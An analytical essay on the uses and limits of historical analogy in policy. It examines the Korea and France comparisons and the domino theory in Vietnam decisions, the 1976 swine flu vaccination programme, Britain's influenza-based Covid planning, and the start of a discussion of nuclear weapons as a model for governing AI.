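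Bundy and Ball were in effect disagreeing about why France lost. American unity was an important difference if France lost because its public gave up, but it would only prolong the war if France lost because its army could not find the guerrillas or win over the villages. Bundy's evidence of unity was also mixed. A Harris poll found 62 percent approval of Johnson's handling of the crisis, but in the Gallup poll Bundy cited, 26 percent wanted to stop military action, 21 percent wanted more of it and 20 percent wanted to continue as before.

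Public support could also change during the war, as Ball's Korean chart was meant to show. By his account, support for the Korean War had settled at about 50 percent as casualties mounted. France had been fighting for seven years when its public gave up, while America had hardly begun. Comparing the two publics at those stages was therefore a poor guide to how Americans would feel after several years of losses.

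Bundy was right to ask the question in writing, and the two wars did differ in many ways. But he spent most of the memorandum on differences that did not affect Ball's main argument.

### "As in Korea, American troops can hold the South"

To "hold" South Vietnam could mean preventing a quick collapse or making the country secure. Bundy told the July meeting that the Viet Cong were not going to throw America out. Ball agreed, but feared that America would "get bogged down" and not win. Both men thought American troops could prevent a quick collapse, but they disagreed about whether the troops could make South Vietnam secure with sacrifices the public would accept, as they had in South Korea.

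In Korea the troops succeeded because the main enemy was a regular army attacking along a front. Once they stopped it on a line across the peninsula, the government behind the line could run the country. This is a fair account of the war after mid-1951, so the causal relation holds in Korea, the source of the analogy.

Several parts of the Korean War had no clear counterpart in Vietnam. North Vietnam had a regular army, but most of the enemy's soldiers in mid-1965 were Viet Cong who already lived in the South. By Bundy's own figures, they probably controlled more than 3 million people in half of the rural area, so no front line separated the enemy from the government. South Vietnam also didn't have much of a government. Lodge, who wanted to send the troops, said that Saigon had no tradition of national government and that he did not think America should take the present one seriously.

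The relation does not hold without a front, because an enemy with no line to defend can decline to fight. When Ball raised this, Wheeler conceded it was possible but thought constant harassment would force the Viet Cong to fight somewhere. Lodge pointed to South Vietnam's seaports, from which American troops could fight on their own terms. That was a good reason to think they could hold the ports.

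The French war is the obvious alternative to the Korean analogy, and it leads to the opposite conclusion. One could test which comparison fit better by watching who chose the time and place of the fighting, and whether villages stayed under government control after the troops moved on. If Vietnam was like Korea, American firepower should have forced the enemy into battles he could not refuse. In 1967 Pentagon analysts found that the enemy was starting most of the firefights and so could largely control his own losses, which favoured the French comparison. Johnson could not have known this in July 1965, but before sending more troops he could have asked the 70,000 Americans already there for figures on who was starting the firefights.

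### The trouble with hindsight

North Vietnam's victory in 1975 does not show that Ball's analogy fitted and the Korean one did not, because luck also affects whether an argument's conclusion turns out right. The editors' introduction to Ball's memorandum calls his warning prophetic, which judges it by the outcome. The case against the Korean conclusion rests instead on facts that Wheeler, Lodge and Bundy had supplied by July 1965, and it would be just as strong if the North had given up in 1968.

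The war's end does not fit Ball's analogy perfectly either. American troops never suffered a defeat like Dien Bien Phu. They left in 1973, and two years later a regular North Vietnamese army with tanks overran the South, which looks more like the North Korean invasion of June 1950 than a guerrilla victory. Someone who knew only that final campaign might think Korea had been the right comparison.

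The fear of China is just as hard to judge in hindsight. *Washington Deterred* argues that conditions in Vietnam discouraged Chinese intervention, and China never entered the ground war in the South. But Johnson never invaded the North, so nobody knows how China would have responded. Between 1965 and 1969 China sent some 320,000 troops to North Vietnam, mostly engineers and anti-aircraft crews, which suggests that the danger was real. When people heed a warning and the danger does not occur, the warning can look like a false alarm afterwards.

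## Falling dominoes as a picture of communist expansion

Johnson's advisers disagreed about which earlier war Vietnam resembled, but most of them agreed about what would follow if South Vietnam fell. They had inherited both that belief and the image of falling dominoes that went with it. On 7 April 1954, while the Viet Minh were besieging Dien Bien Phu, a reporter asked President Eisenhower why Indochina (Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia) mattered to the free world. Eisenhower mentioned the materials it produced and the people who might come under a dictatorship. He then described a "falling domino" principle, according to the transcript in the American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference* (1954). Once the first domino in a row is knocked over, it is a "certainty" that the last one "will go over very quickly".

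A few sentences later he described a "possible sequence of events" in which Burma, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula and Indonesia followed Indochina. The historian Edwin Moïse, in *The Domino Theory*, notes the contradiction and thinks Eisenhower believed only that the danger was very great. At a National Security Council meeting the day before, Eisenhower had objected to the idea that losing Indochina would necessarily mean losing the rest of Southeast Asia. Minutes later he called Indochina the first in a row of dominoes. On both days he spoke of certainty when he used the image and more cautiously when he didn't.

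### What a row of dominoes does

In a row of dominoes, each piece knocks over the next. No piece stays standing, and the row falls too fast for most people to stop it partway, so the obvious place to prevent the fall is at the first piece. Applied to countries, the analogy implies that each communist victory causes the next, that the victories come quickly, that no government in their path can hold out, and that they can be stopped only at the start.

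Physics supports much of this, at least for a tidy row. Ding, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *How Fast are Elastic Domino Waves?*, begin with a simple model of thin, rigid, perfectly elastic dominoes, all the same size and evenly spaced:

Ω²ₙ₊₁ = f²Ω²ₙ + b

Here Ωₙ is how fast domino n turns just after its neighbour hits it, f is a fraction below 1 that depends on the spacing, and b is a fixed amount that comes from the energy each domino releases as it topples. If the dominoes stand half their own height apart, f² is about 0.92, so the effect of the first push shrinks by about 8 percent at each collision, and less than 2 percent is left after fifty collisions. The row keeps falling because of b. Every domino has its own stored energy, so a light tap eventually produces the same wave as a hard shove.

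The counterpart of b would be a government so unstable that a small disturbance brings it down. Eisenhower's image implies that every country from Burma to Indonesia has such a government, and that the countries are equal and evenly spaced. Even real dominoes can stop falling if they are unequal or unevenly spaced. *Domino Magnification* (2013) calculates how much bigger each piece can be than the last before the row stops. Anyone can also stop an ordinary row by removing a few pieces ahead of the wave.

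### Four ways for one country to bring down another

Dominoes push each other over in only one way, but one country's fall could cause another's through at least four mechanisms, which would produce different patterns. Moïse complains that supporters of the theory were vague about how this would happen, and often did not say whether they expected Soviet, Chinese or local communists to take over.

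| Mechanism | Countries at risk | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Those a communist army can reach | Armies cross borders, nearest countries first |
| Aid to rebels | Neighbours that already have a rebellion | Slow gains, mostly near the border |
| Imitation | Countries with similar grievances, near or far | Local movements grow after a success abroad |
| Loss of faith in a protector | Countries that rely on American promises | Many governments shift at once, often by making deals |

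Invasion looks most like a row of falling dominoes, and Moïse traces the domino theory largely to Hitler's conquests after Munich. In 1963, President Kennedy combined several of the mechanisms when he said that losing South Vietnam would give China a better position for a guerrilla assault on Malaya and create the impression that communism was the wave of the future.

Burma was an awkward case for the domino theory. It did not fall after China became communist in 1949, although the two countries had a long, almost undefended border, a territorial dispute, and roads leading from China into Burma. Anticommunist forces were also raiding China from Burmese soil, which gave the Chinese an excuse to attack. Indochina had about 5 percent of China's population and barely touched Burma, so it is hard to see how a communist victory there could have brought Burma down through invasion or aid to rebels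 when the one in China had not. Loss of faith in America would not explain such a fall either, because Burma hardly relied on America.

Still, the theory reflected a real pattern. Moïse points out that nearly every state under communist rule at the time of the Vietnam War already had a communist neighbour when its own communists took power. The exceptions were Cuba and the Soviet Union. The Soviet army brought communism to much of Eastern Europe, but it was reasonable to think that a country with a communist neighbour was more likely to become communist itself.

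### The CIA's answer in June 1964

In March 1964 the National Security Council made a version of the domino theory official policy. Its statement of objectives, in *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam*, predicted that without an independent, non-communist South Vietnam, almost all of Southeast Asia would probably fall under communist dominance or come to terms with communism. The White House did not ask the CIA whether this was true until after the policy was adopted.

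The agency's Board of National Estimates, a panel of senior analysts under Sherman Kent, replied on 9 June in the CIA's *Would the Loss of South Vietnam and Laos Precipitate a "Domino Effect"* (1964). The analysts assumed a clear communist victory in both countries and an American withdrawal. They predicted that this would affect every country in the region directly and at the same time, rather than as a "shock wave passing from one nation to the next". Cambodia might fall to communism quickly, but probably no other country would. Any further spread would take time, during which events might turn against the communists.

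The analysts did expect the loss of South Vietnam to be "profoundly damaging" to America's position, chiefly because America had promised so often and so publicly to prevent it. They thought some governments would move closer to the communists, but how far would depend a good deal on what America did next. In effect, they rejected the domino picture and accepted a milder form of the argument about loss of faith. Their reasoning also implied that each new promise to save South Vietnam would make losing it more harmful.

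William Bundy, the assistant secretary of state for the Far East, had the memorandum added to the papers for a meeting in Rusk's conference room on 15 June. It had little visible effect. When Johnson asked whether the theory was valid, Rusk, McNamara, the Joint Chiefs and the CIA's own director, John McCone, all told him it was. In a Harris poll the following February, 78 percent of Americans said the communists would take over all of Southeast Asia if the United States withdrew from South Vietnam, and 10 percent disagreed.

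Moïse considers the theory an important part of Johnson's motive for sending troops, and McNamara confirmed that he had believed it at the time, though he later called it mistaken. But people's willingness to fight also affected whether they believed the theory. Few officials applied it to China in the late 1940s, when acting on it would have taken enormous resources. They took it up for Indochina, which looked like it would take fewer resources to defend, and belief faded as the American force in Vietnam grew past 500,000. Eisenhower himself let the French lose at Dien Bien Phu, then explained that he was working to keep the other dominoes standing. The image probably did more to rule out a middle position than to create the wish to fight. Vietnam was moderately important, but it was hard for a president to say so while everybody was talking about dominoes.

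### What fell after 1975

South Vietnam fell on 30 April 1975. The table sets the two forecasts from 1964 beside what happened.

| Country | March 1964 objectives | June 1964 memorandum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | Communist dominance | Faster accommodation, possibly a quick fall | Communist two weeks before Saigon fell |
| Laos | Communist dominance | Assumed lost | Communist by the end of 1975 |
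| Thailand | Might hold for a while, under grave pressure | Shift towards neutrality | Had American forces leave, but stayed non-communist |
| Burma | Accommodation with communism | Little change | Kept its own military government |
| Malaysia | Takeover by Indonesia | More pressure from Indonesia | Independent and non-communist |
| Indonesia | Likely to become communist | Bolder towards Malaysia | Anticommunist, after the army crushed the communists in 1965–66 |
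| Philippines | Shaky | No change of government policy | Remained an American ally |

None of the places Eisenhower had named beyond Indochina became communist. Even within Indochina, the countries did not fall like dominoes. Cambodia fell first, and Moïse argues that Hanoi could have completed its victory in Laos much earlier but held back because doing so might have complicated the struggle for South Vietnam. In the 1980s Thailand and communist China sided against the communist governments of Indochina, which someone relying on the domino analogy would not have expected.

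The CIA analysts' forecast proved much more accurate than the National Security Council's. However, both forecasts were about losing South Vietnam in the mid-1960s, and it fell a decade later, after a long American war. Defenders of the theory say the war protected Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia, which were vulnerable in the early 1960s, when China was aggressive. By 1975, they argue, those countries had grown stronger and China had become less aggressive. The geographer Patrick O'Sullivan quotes Henry Kissinger's remark that Lee Kuan Yew, the prime minister of Singapore, clearly thought the theory might be valid. Lee knew the region far better than most Americans did, though he also had good reason to want them to stay.

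As with the fear of China, the lack of a disaster does not refute a warning that leaders heeded, and *The Domino Theory Reconsidered* defends the theory on this ground. But the lack of a disaster doesn't confirm the warning either, and nobody can rerun the 1960s without American troops in Vietnam. Historians can only check particular causal claims. The most specific is that the American stand gave Indonesian officers the confidence to defeat the communists in 1965, and Moïse finds the evidence for it very thin.

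Even if the war did give other countries time to grow stronger, that would support a different theory, because dominoes don't become sturdier over time. If Thailand could become strong enough to survive the loss of Vietnam, then its fall was never certain, and Washington should have compared what it would take to delay defeat in Vietnam by ten years with what it would take to strengthen Thailand directly.

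### How much countries catch from their neighbours

The general claim that political change spreads between neighbours is easier to test. Leeson and Dean (2009) tested it for democracy in *The Democratic Domino Theory*, using data on more than 130 countries between 1850 and 2000. They scored each country from −10 (total autocracy) to +10 (total democracy) and measured changes over four-year periods. They then estimated how much of the average change in bordering countries each country "caught".

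Leeson and Dean estimated that a country's democracy score changes by about 11 percent of the average change among its neighbours. If the United States dropped seven points, from 10 to 3, Canada, which has no other neighbour, would lose 0.11 × 7, or about 0.8 points. Mexico also borders Guatemala and Belize, so it would lose a third as much, about 0.26 points. When Leeson and Dean allowed for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide events in particular years, the estimate often fell to 5 percent or less.

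If countries stood in a row, each bordering only the ones before and after it, a ten-point change in the first would directly move the second by 0.55 points at the 11 percent rate, and that would move the third by about 0.03. The change dies out almost at once because nothing corresponds to b, the energy that each domino adds as it falls. The domino image correctly implies that each country influences the next, but it can make this weak tendency look like a certainty because it also implies that the influence stays strong enough to reach the end of the row.

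Leeson and Dean studied democracy and accept that communism might have spread more strongly. They did not test any of the mechanisms. Neighbours may also change together because the same regional event affects them both, in which case even 11 percent overstates how much they influence each other. *Comparing the Spread of Capitalism and Democracy* applies the same method to economic systems and finds a similarly modest rate.

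*Diffusion is No Illusion*, by Brinks and Coppedge, seems more favourable to the theory, as it finds strong support for the idea that countries become more like their immediate neighbours over time. The two results are compatible, because a small effect can still be real and may add up over decades. But governments would have plenty of time to respond to gradual convergence, and almost none if countries fell as quickly as Eisenhower's dominoes.

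O'Sullivan looked at political violence instead, and found that only 30 of 119 deadly incidents in 1993 involved cross-border activity. In the second half of the year, 5 of the 10 new outbreaks were next door to countries that had already had violence. He took this as a sign that new outbreaks were as likely in isolation as beside an old one. This evidence is weak because he covered a single year and did not work out how many outbreaks would have had violent neighbours by chance.

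The best example of a domino effect is the collapse of communist rule rather than its spread. In 1989 communist governments fell across Eastern Europe within months, and people in one country surely took heart from events in the next. However, the governments fell after it became clear that the Soviet Union would no longer send troops to save them. They could not survive without that support, and they all lost it at the same time. This is closer to the simultaneous effect that the CIA's analysts described than to a shock wave.

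### Backing down and reputation

The argument about loss of faith applies even to countries that are far apart. Its proponents thought that if America abandoned South Vietnam, its allies everywhere would doubt its promises and its enemies would test them. Defense Priorities' *The Domino Theory refuses to fall* (2024), a commentary critical of this thinking, argues that both candidates in that year's American presidential election still believed something similar.

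Whether governments really reason this way is a factual question. *Dominoes and bandwagons* (Jervis and Snyder, 1991) includes work on whether the Soviet Union actually inferred weak resolve from American retreats. Some political scientists argue that a state that has backed down once looks more likely to do so again. Others argue that governments pay more attention to a state's present power and what it has at stake, so a retreat from somewhere unimportant reveals little about whether it would defend somewhere vital. Moïse thinks the domino theorists assumed that neither America's friends nor its enemies could understand a policy of defending some places and not others.

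Events after 1975 do not settle the matter. Thailand loosened its ties with America, while Japan and the Philippines kept their alliances, roughly as the CIA had forecast. Some Americans blamed the defeat for Soviet boldness in Angola and later in Afghanistan, but the Soviets had local reasons for acting in both places. At most, these events suggest that leaving Vietnam did some damage to America's reputation, and that the damage varied greatly between countries.

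### "The first fall must be prevented at any cost"

The domino analogy is meant to show that America had to stop South Vietnam from falling, whatever it took. This assumes that each fall causes the next and that nobody can interrupt the process later. In a neat row of dominoes, each fall does cause the next, but anyone who can get ahead of the falling pieces could still stop the rest. The analogy also doesn't justify unlimited effort, because even if the whole row is sure to fall, saving the first piece is worth no more than saving the row.

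The push could correspond to several things in Southeast Asia, from invasion to lost confidence, and anyone using the analogy would need to pick one and show that it was strong enough. They would also need a counterpart to the stored energy that lets a light push topple a domino. Laos and Cambodia had weak governments, but it was far from clear that Thailand or Malaysia would fall so easily.

The difference that most weakens the analogy is that governments, unlike dominoes, can see trouble coming and prepare for it. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, conceded as much in May 1954, five weeks after Eisenhower's press conference. He said that the theory assumed each country would face the threat alone, and that it need not apply if the countries formed an alliance.

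China's fall in 1949 is the obvious rival analogy, since it suggests that most neighbours of a new communist state do not become communist themselves. Officials in 1964 could have tested both analogies against what had happened since North Vietnam became communist in 1954. If countries fell like dominoes, the rest of the region should have become communist within a few years. Ten years later, communists held much of Laos and were gaining ground in South Vietnam, both of which bordered the North, but Cambodia, Thailand, Burma and Malaya had not fallen.

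## Past influenza as a guide to the outbreaks of 1976 and 2020

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, began falling ill with respiratory infections. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had caught a swine influenza virus. Specialists believed that a virus of this kind had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans. Within six weeks President Ford asked Congress to pay for enough vaccine for everyone in the United States.

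The pandemic never came. Joseph Califano, who took over the federal health department the following year, asked Neustadt, a political scientist, and Fineberg, a physician, to work out how officials had reached the decision. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) reconstructed the decision from files and interviews. Neustadt later drew on such cases when he and Ernest May designed a general method for policymakers.

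### What the likeness rested on

Nobody in 1976 had a sample of the 1918 virus, because scientists did not learn to isolate influenza viruses until the 1930s. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* explains that they had inferred what the virus was like from survivors' blood, which contained antibodies to swine influenza. Antibodies recognise proteins on the surface of a virus, so the only known similarity between the 1918 and swine viruses was in their surface proteins.

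That likeness was relevant to whether the virus would spread, because swine-type influenza had stopped circulating widely among people in the 1920s and hardly anyone under 50 would have antibodies to it. But the likeness didn't show how ill the virus would make people. Specialists did not know why the 1918 virus had been so deadly, and no laboratory test could measure how dangerous a new virus was. The same type of virus had caused only mild illness when it was still infecting people in the 1920s.

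Many specialists were already expecting a pandemic. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the most respected of them, had just argued in the New York Times that pandemics came every eleven years, citing 1946, 1957 and 1968. Neustadt and Fineberg countered with a historical review that found ten definite pandemics in 250 years, between 10 and 49 years apart. The average gap was 24 years, or 12 if ten possible pandemics are included. Before the Fort Dix outbreak, then, the chance of a pandemic in any given year was roughly 4 to 8 percent.

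By March investigators knew of 13 soldiers who had been ill with the virus, one of whom had died. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 had caught it. The government's vaccine advisers found one death in about a dozen cases worrying, but one death in 500 infections is only 0.2 percent. Investigators could trace every human case they found outside the camp to pigs. Recruits live in crowded barracks under a lot of stress, so a virus that spreads among them may not spread in an ordinary town.

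### How "possible" became "will"

When the advisers met on 10 March, most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but nobody said a number aloud, and few expected the illness to be severe. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that if the virus had a 2 percent chance of spreading, and a 2 percent chance of being as severe as the 1918 flu if it spread, the chance of both was 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500.

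Three days later David Sencer, the director of the CDC, finished a memorandum that described widespread swine influenza as a "strong possibility" and mentioned the deaths of 1918 in its second numbered fact. On 15 March David Mathews, the health secretary, wrote to the budget director that the 1918 virus was coming back and that "this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976". Nobody had found any new evidence in those five days. Mathews had treated spread as certain, assumed the virus would be as deadly as in 1918, and doubled the 1918 death toll because the population had doubled.

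Sencer's memorandum also treated ordering the vaccine and injecting people with it as one decision, though officials could have decided them separately. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, so the government had about two weeks to decide whether to order it. It didn't have to decide whether to inject anyone until the vaccine was ready, months later. At the March meeting, Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, asked what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, but according to a reporter who was there, nobody answered him.

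Sencer's staff argued against stockpiling because vaccination took two weeks to produce immunity, and air travel might carry the virus across the country faster than clinics could respond. But the government had never said what would change its mind, so it had no way to take account of good news. In July Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Because he treated the probability as unknown, his answer didn't reflect that most specialists by then thought it was falling every week.

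Accounts differ on how much the memory of 1918 affected the response in 1976. When Mathews's staff first heard about the virus, their meeting turned into an exchange of family stories about 1918. Cooper's father, a doctor, had told him ghastly ones. Mathews sent copies of a new history of the pandemic to colleagues and to Ford. However, Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, maintain that the CDC deliberately played down 1918 and compared the virus with the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968. Their account is hard to reconcile with Sencer's own memorandum, although he never predicted that the disease would be as severe as in 1918.

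The officials had other motives too. Several advisers saw a chance to show the public what preventive medicine could do, and Mathews thought any politician would have to act after hearing that the risk was "unknown". Other governments knew about 1918 and did much less. Canadian advisers recommended vaccine for half the population, Britain planned for high-risk groups, and the World Health Organization preferred to wait and see. But Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, attributes the organisation's policy to how little vaccine its members could make, so its caution doesn't necessarily mean that it judged the analogy differently. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 would have been reason enough to make a vaccine, but officials probably wouldn't have tried to inject some 200 million people within months if they hadn't been thinking of 1918.

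### Forty million vaccinations

Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, which delayed the first injections until 1 October. By 16 December the programme had vaccinated more than 40 million people, twice as many as in any previous influenza season. In that time doctors found only one new human case that they could not trace directly to pigs.

In November, doctors in Minnesota and elsewhere began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, in people who had recently had the vaccine. The government suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination against swine influenza. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) reports 1,098 cases nationwide between October and January, including 532 patients who had recently been vaccinated and 543 who had not. Since most Americans were unvaccinated,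 these similar counts meant a much higher rate among the vaccinated. The excess risk was just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or about 400 extra cases among the 40 million people vaccinated. Neustadt and Fineberg give the risk of death as 1 in 2 million, which implies about 20 deaths. A committee of the National Academies later concluded that the evidence favoured a causal link in adults.

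Califano dismissed Sencer in February 1977. Sencer and Millar argue that if the virus had been spreading, its dangers would have made the vaccine's risk look tiny. They are surely right, but by October there was little sign that the virus was spreading.

### "This virus will behave like that of 1918"

The word "behave" covers two conclusions, that the virus would spread worldwide and that it would kill on the scale of 1918. The five checks give different results for the two.

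The argument that the 1976 virus would spread had a plausible causal basis. A virus that few people are immune to can infect a great many of them, as happened in 1957 and 1968, and people under 50 lacked antibodies to the 1976 virus. But a virus also has to pass easily from person to person, and there was no sign outside Fort Dix that this one did. Even inside the camp, that winter's ordinary influenza strain soon displaced it.

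The argument for severity fails because it identifies no causal relation. Nobody knew what had made the 1918 virus so lethal, so nobody could look for the same cause at Fort Dix. A known difference also weakened the conclusion, since many victims in 1918 died of bacterial pneumonia, which doctors in 1976 could treat with antibiotics.

The mild swine-type influenza of the 1920s matched the Fort Dix virus as well as the 1918 influenza did, but suggested a milder disease. Other animal viruses had occasionally infected a few people and then died out, which suggested that this one might not spread widely. Officials could have tested these analogies against 1918 by watching the southern hemisphere, where the influenza season peaks in the middle of the year. A pandemic virus might well have appeared there first, and those cases would have helped show how severe the disease was. When the advisers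 met again in late June, nobody had found any such cases there. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine and had backed the programme in March, now argued for stockpiling the vaccine.

A virus can spread widely without being especially deadly. In 2009 another influenza virus from pigs did cause a pandemic, and it killed about 12,500 Americans in its first year, a small fraction of the toll in 1918.

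### Precaution without a forecast

The best defence of the 1976 officials is that they didn't need to predict a pandemic to prepare for one. In *Managing and reducing uncertainty in an emerging influenza pandemic*, Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues (2009) write that early in an outbreak, officials usually have to choose between a small, nearly certain harm from acting and an uncertain chance of a much greater harm from the disease. Sencer and Millar think it better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake.

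A simple calculation shows when this is right. Let p be the chance of an epidemic, L the loss if one comes and nobody has prepared, e the share of that loss a programme would prevent, and C the programme's cost. On average, the programme saves more than it costs if

p × e × L > C

Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) analysed the economics of the swine influenza programme using experts' estimates. They worked with a 10 percent chance of an epidemic and thought that an unprepared country could lose more than $6 billion. Sencer's budget was $134 million. If we suppose that the programme would have prevented half the loss, the expected saving was 0.10 × 0.5 × $6 billion, or $300 million, more than twice the cost. The programme would have broken even at a probability of about 4.5 percent. Someone who thought there was a 90 percent chance that nothing would happen could therefore have supported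 it quite consistently. (Schoenbaum and colleagues' fuller analysis was less generous. It favoured leaving out people under 25, and even then the programme paid only if more than 59 percent of the adults accepted the vaccine.)

The 1918 pandemic is relevant because it showed how bad influenza could be. If an epidemic like that would have cost $60 billion, the break-even probability falls below half a percent. Used this way, the analogy supplies a value for L without requiring anyone to believe that the new virus will be as deadly as the old one.

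It can't supply p, though, and action is justified only if p is greater than C divided by eL. Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that an "unknown" probability must at least be greater than zero, and that this was enough for action. By that standard, any imaginable disaster would justify any amount of spending.

The same calculation shows why it mattered to separate making the vaccine from giving it. Once the government had spent about $100 million of the budget on the vaccine, vaccinating people would cost another $34 million, which was worthwhile only if the chance of an epidemic was still above about 1.1 percent. If that chance had fallen to 0.5 percent by October, the expected saving would have been $15 million, less than the cost of the injections even before counting side effects.

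Kilbourne still defended immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. He had a point, since keeping the vaccine in a stockpile until an outbreak would have prevented less of the loss if the virus had spread quickly, which means a lower e in the formula. But delaying the decision to vaccinate until the vaccine was ready would not have lowered e. Officials could have ordered the vaccine in March, planned the clinics over the summer, and then decided whether the danger was still large enough to justify using them.

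### Planning for influenza and meeting a coronavirus

Britain later made nearly the opposite mistake to the Americans of 1976, who had prepared too much for a pandemic that never arrived. It was underprepared for Covid-19, partly because it had expected influenza. Before the pandemic, many people assumed that Britain was among the best-prepared countries in the world, according to VaccineNation's *UK COVID-19 Inquiry demands fundamental change*, but the public inquiry's first report rejected that assumption in July 2024. The inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, said that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", according to Ireland (2024), in *UK Government ‘failed citizens’ with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*. The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reports that she criticised officials for planning solely for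 influenza and thought better preparation might have reduced both the deaths and the economic damage.

The most harmful assumption was probably that nobody could stop the disease from spreading. Britain's influenza strategy, which dated from 2011, described trying to do so as a waste of resources. That is reasonable for influenza, because an infected person typically infects the next within about three days, which leaves little time to find and isolate contacts. For the first strains of the coronavirus, the interval was about five or six days. A small share of patients also caused most of the new infections, so tracing contacts and banning gatherings could achieve more. The assumption was false for the coronavirus. South Korea kept its first wave small largely by testing and tracing, and New Zealand went more than three months in 2020 without finding a case of local transmission. Britain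 might not have been able to match New Zealand, which is remote and had few infections when it closed its borders.

On 12 March 2020 the British government stopped testing and tracing in the community. This was consistent with its influenza strategy, but the government was also short of tests, so it is hard to tell how much the analogy with influenza affected the decision. The analogy probably did more damage in the years before, because a government that doesn't expect to trace contacts during a pandemic has little reason to pay for the laboratories and staff it would need.

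Influenza was also a poor guide to treatment and vaccines. Britain had stockpiled the antiviral drug Tamiflu, which does nothing against a coronavirus. Planners could expect an influenza vaccine within about six months, because manufacturers make a new one every year. But no regulator had licensed a coronavirus vaccine for people. Scientists still produced one in under a year, much faster than most had expected.

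British planners also considered other diseases. The government's 2017 risk register included new infections other than influenza, but the government expected one to cause only up to about 100 deaths. Someone reasoning from SARS would reach roughly the same estimate. That coronavirus killed about 800 people worldwide in 2003 before health workers contained it. SARS patients were most infectious once they were clearly ill, so isolating the sick worked well. People with Covid-19 often infected others before they had any symptoms, as people with influenza can. SARS was therefore a poor guide to how large the outbreak would become, but planners also couldn't rely on influenza to judge whether anyone could slow it down.

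Preparing for influenza still helped in 2020. Ministers based their emergency legislation on a draft bill for an influenza pandemic, and Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London adapted its influenza model. Hospitals drew on the influenza stockpile for masks and gloves, although it contained no gowns.

Putting influenza first was also sensible, since it had caused four pandemics in the previous hundred years or so and coronaviruses had caused none. But the same calculation justifies spending something on less likely diseases if they could be bad enough. SARS had killed about one in ten known patients, and MERS, another coronavirus, about one in three. Extra testing laboratories would have helped against any of these diseases, including influenza.

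## Nuclear weapons as a model for governing AI

People planning for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from nuclear weapons. They have no close precedent for governing it, whereas planners who expected influenza in 2020 had at least a century of pandemics to learn from. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, suggested that very powerful AI might need an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Others want an AI version of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

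The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in LawAI's *AI is Like…* (2023). He sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, how people use it, or its side effects. Nuclear weapons appear among the uses, as an example of a "critical strategic asset". Maas thinks this comparison draws policymakers' attention to geopolitics, races between states and proliferation, while "the new electricity", in the same group, draws it to industry, widespread use and inequality. He also suggests that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, though the conclusions people draw from it can be wrong.

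### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that try to learn from the nuclear case. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works in English, then followed up the references in them. Each work had to be mainly about AI's risks or governance and had to draw explicitly on nuclear history or theory. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case, and works that made no recommendations for AI. People who think the comparison is useless have little reason to write a work that would qualify, so the review is a better guide to how researchers use the analogy than to how often it succeeds.

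Some of the works are about how societies respond to a dangerous technology before it fully exists. In the years before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to get his colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret, with limited success at best. Soviet spies later infiltrated the Manhattan Project. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that AI developers should not put off safety research until the last moment in the hope that secrecy will keep rivals far behind.

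A larger group of works deals with rivalry between states and borrows ideas about deterrence and keeping weapons from spreading. Others propose international institutions, very often modelled on the IAEA, though most also stress that inspectors would find software much harder to monitor than uranium. The remaining works concern safety rules within a country and usually draw on nuclear power stations rather than the bomb. One proposal would require AI developers to show in advance that certain risks fall below a fixed threshold, as operators of nuclear plants must.

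Critics of the analogy usually list differences. AI has thousands of uses, while a nuclear weapon has one. Private firms build most advanced AI, whereas governments built the bomb, and software is easier to hide than a uranium plant. Hiroshima also showed what an atomic bomb could do, but people still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe a new rivalry and how it differs from the old one. It can help them avoid policies that failed before. It can also make bold proposals easier to discuss. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed, but anyone who now proposes international control of AI can point out that great powers once took such an idea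 seriously.

This defence works well for borrowing concepts and options, since neither commits anyone to a claim about AI, but less well for warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it would have locked in America's lead, and that rivals will reject AI plans that do the same. They may well be right, but only if the same cause operates in both cases, so a warning needs checking as much as a recommendation does.

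### "Controlling a scarce input slows the spread"

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. They infer from the nuclear case that a government can slow the spread of a dangerous technology by controlling an input that is essential and hard to make.

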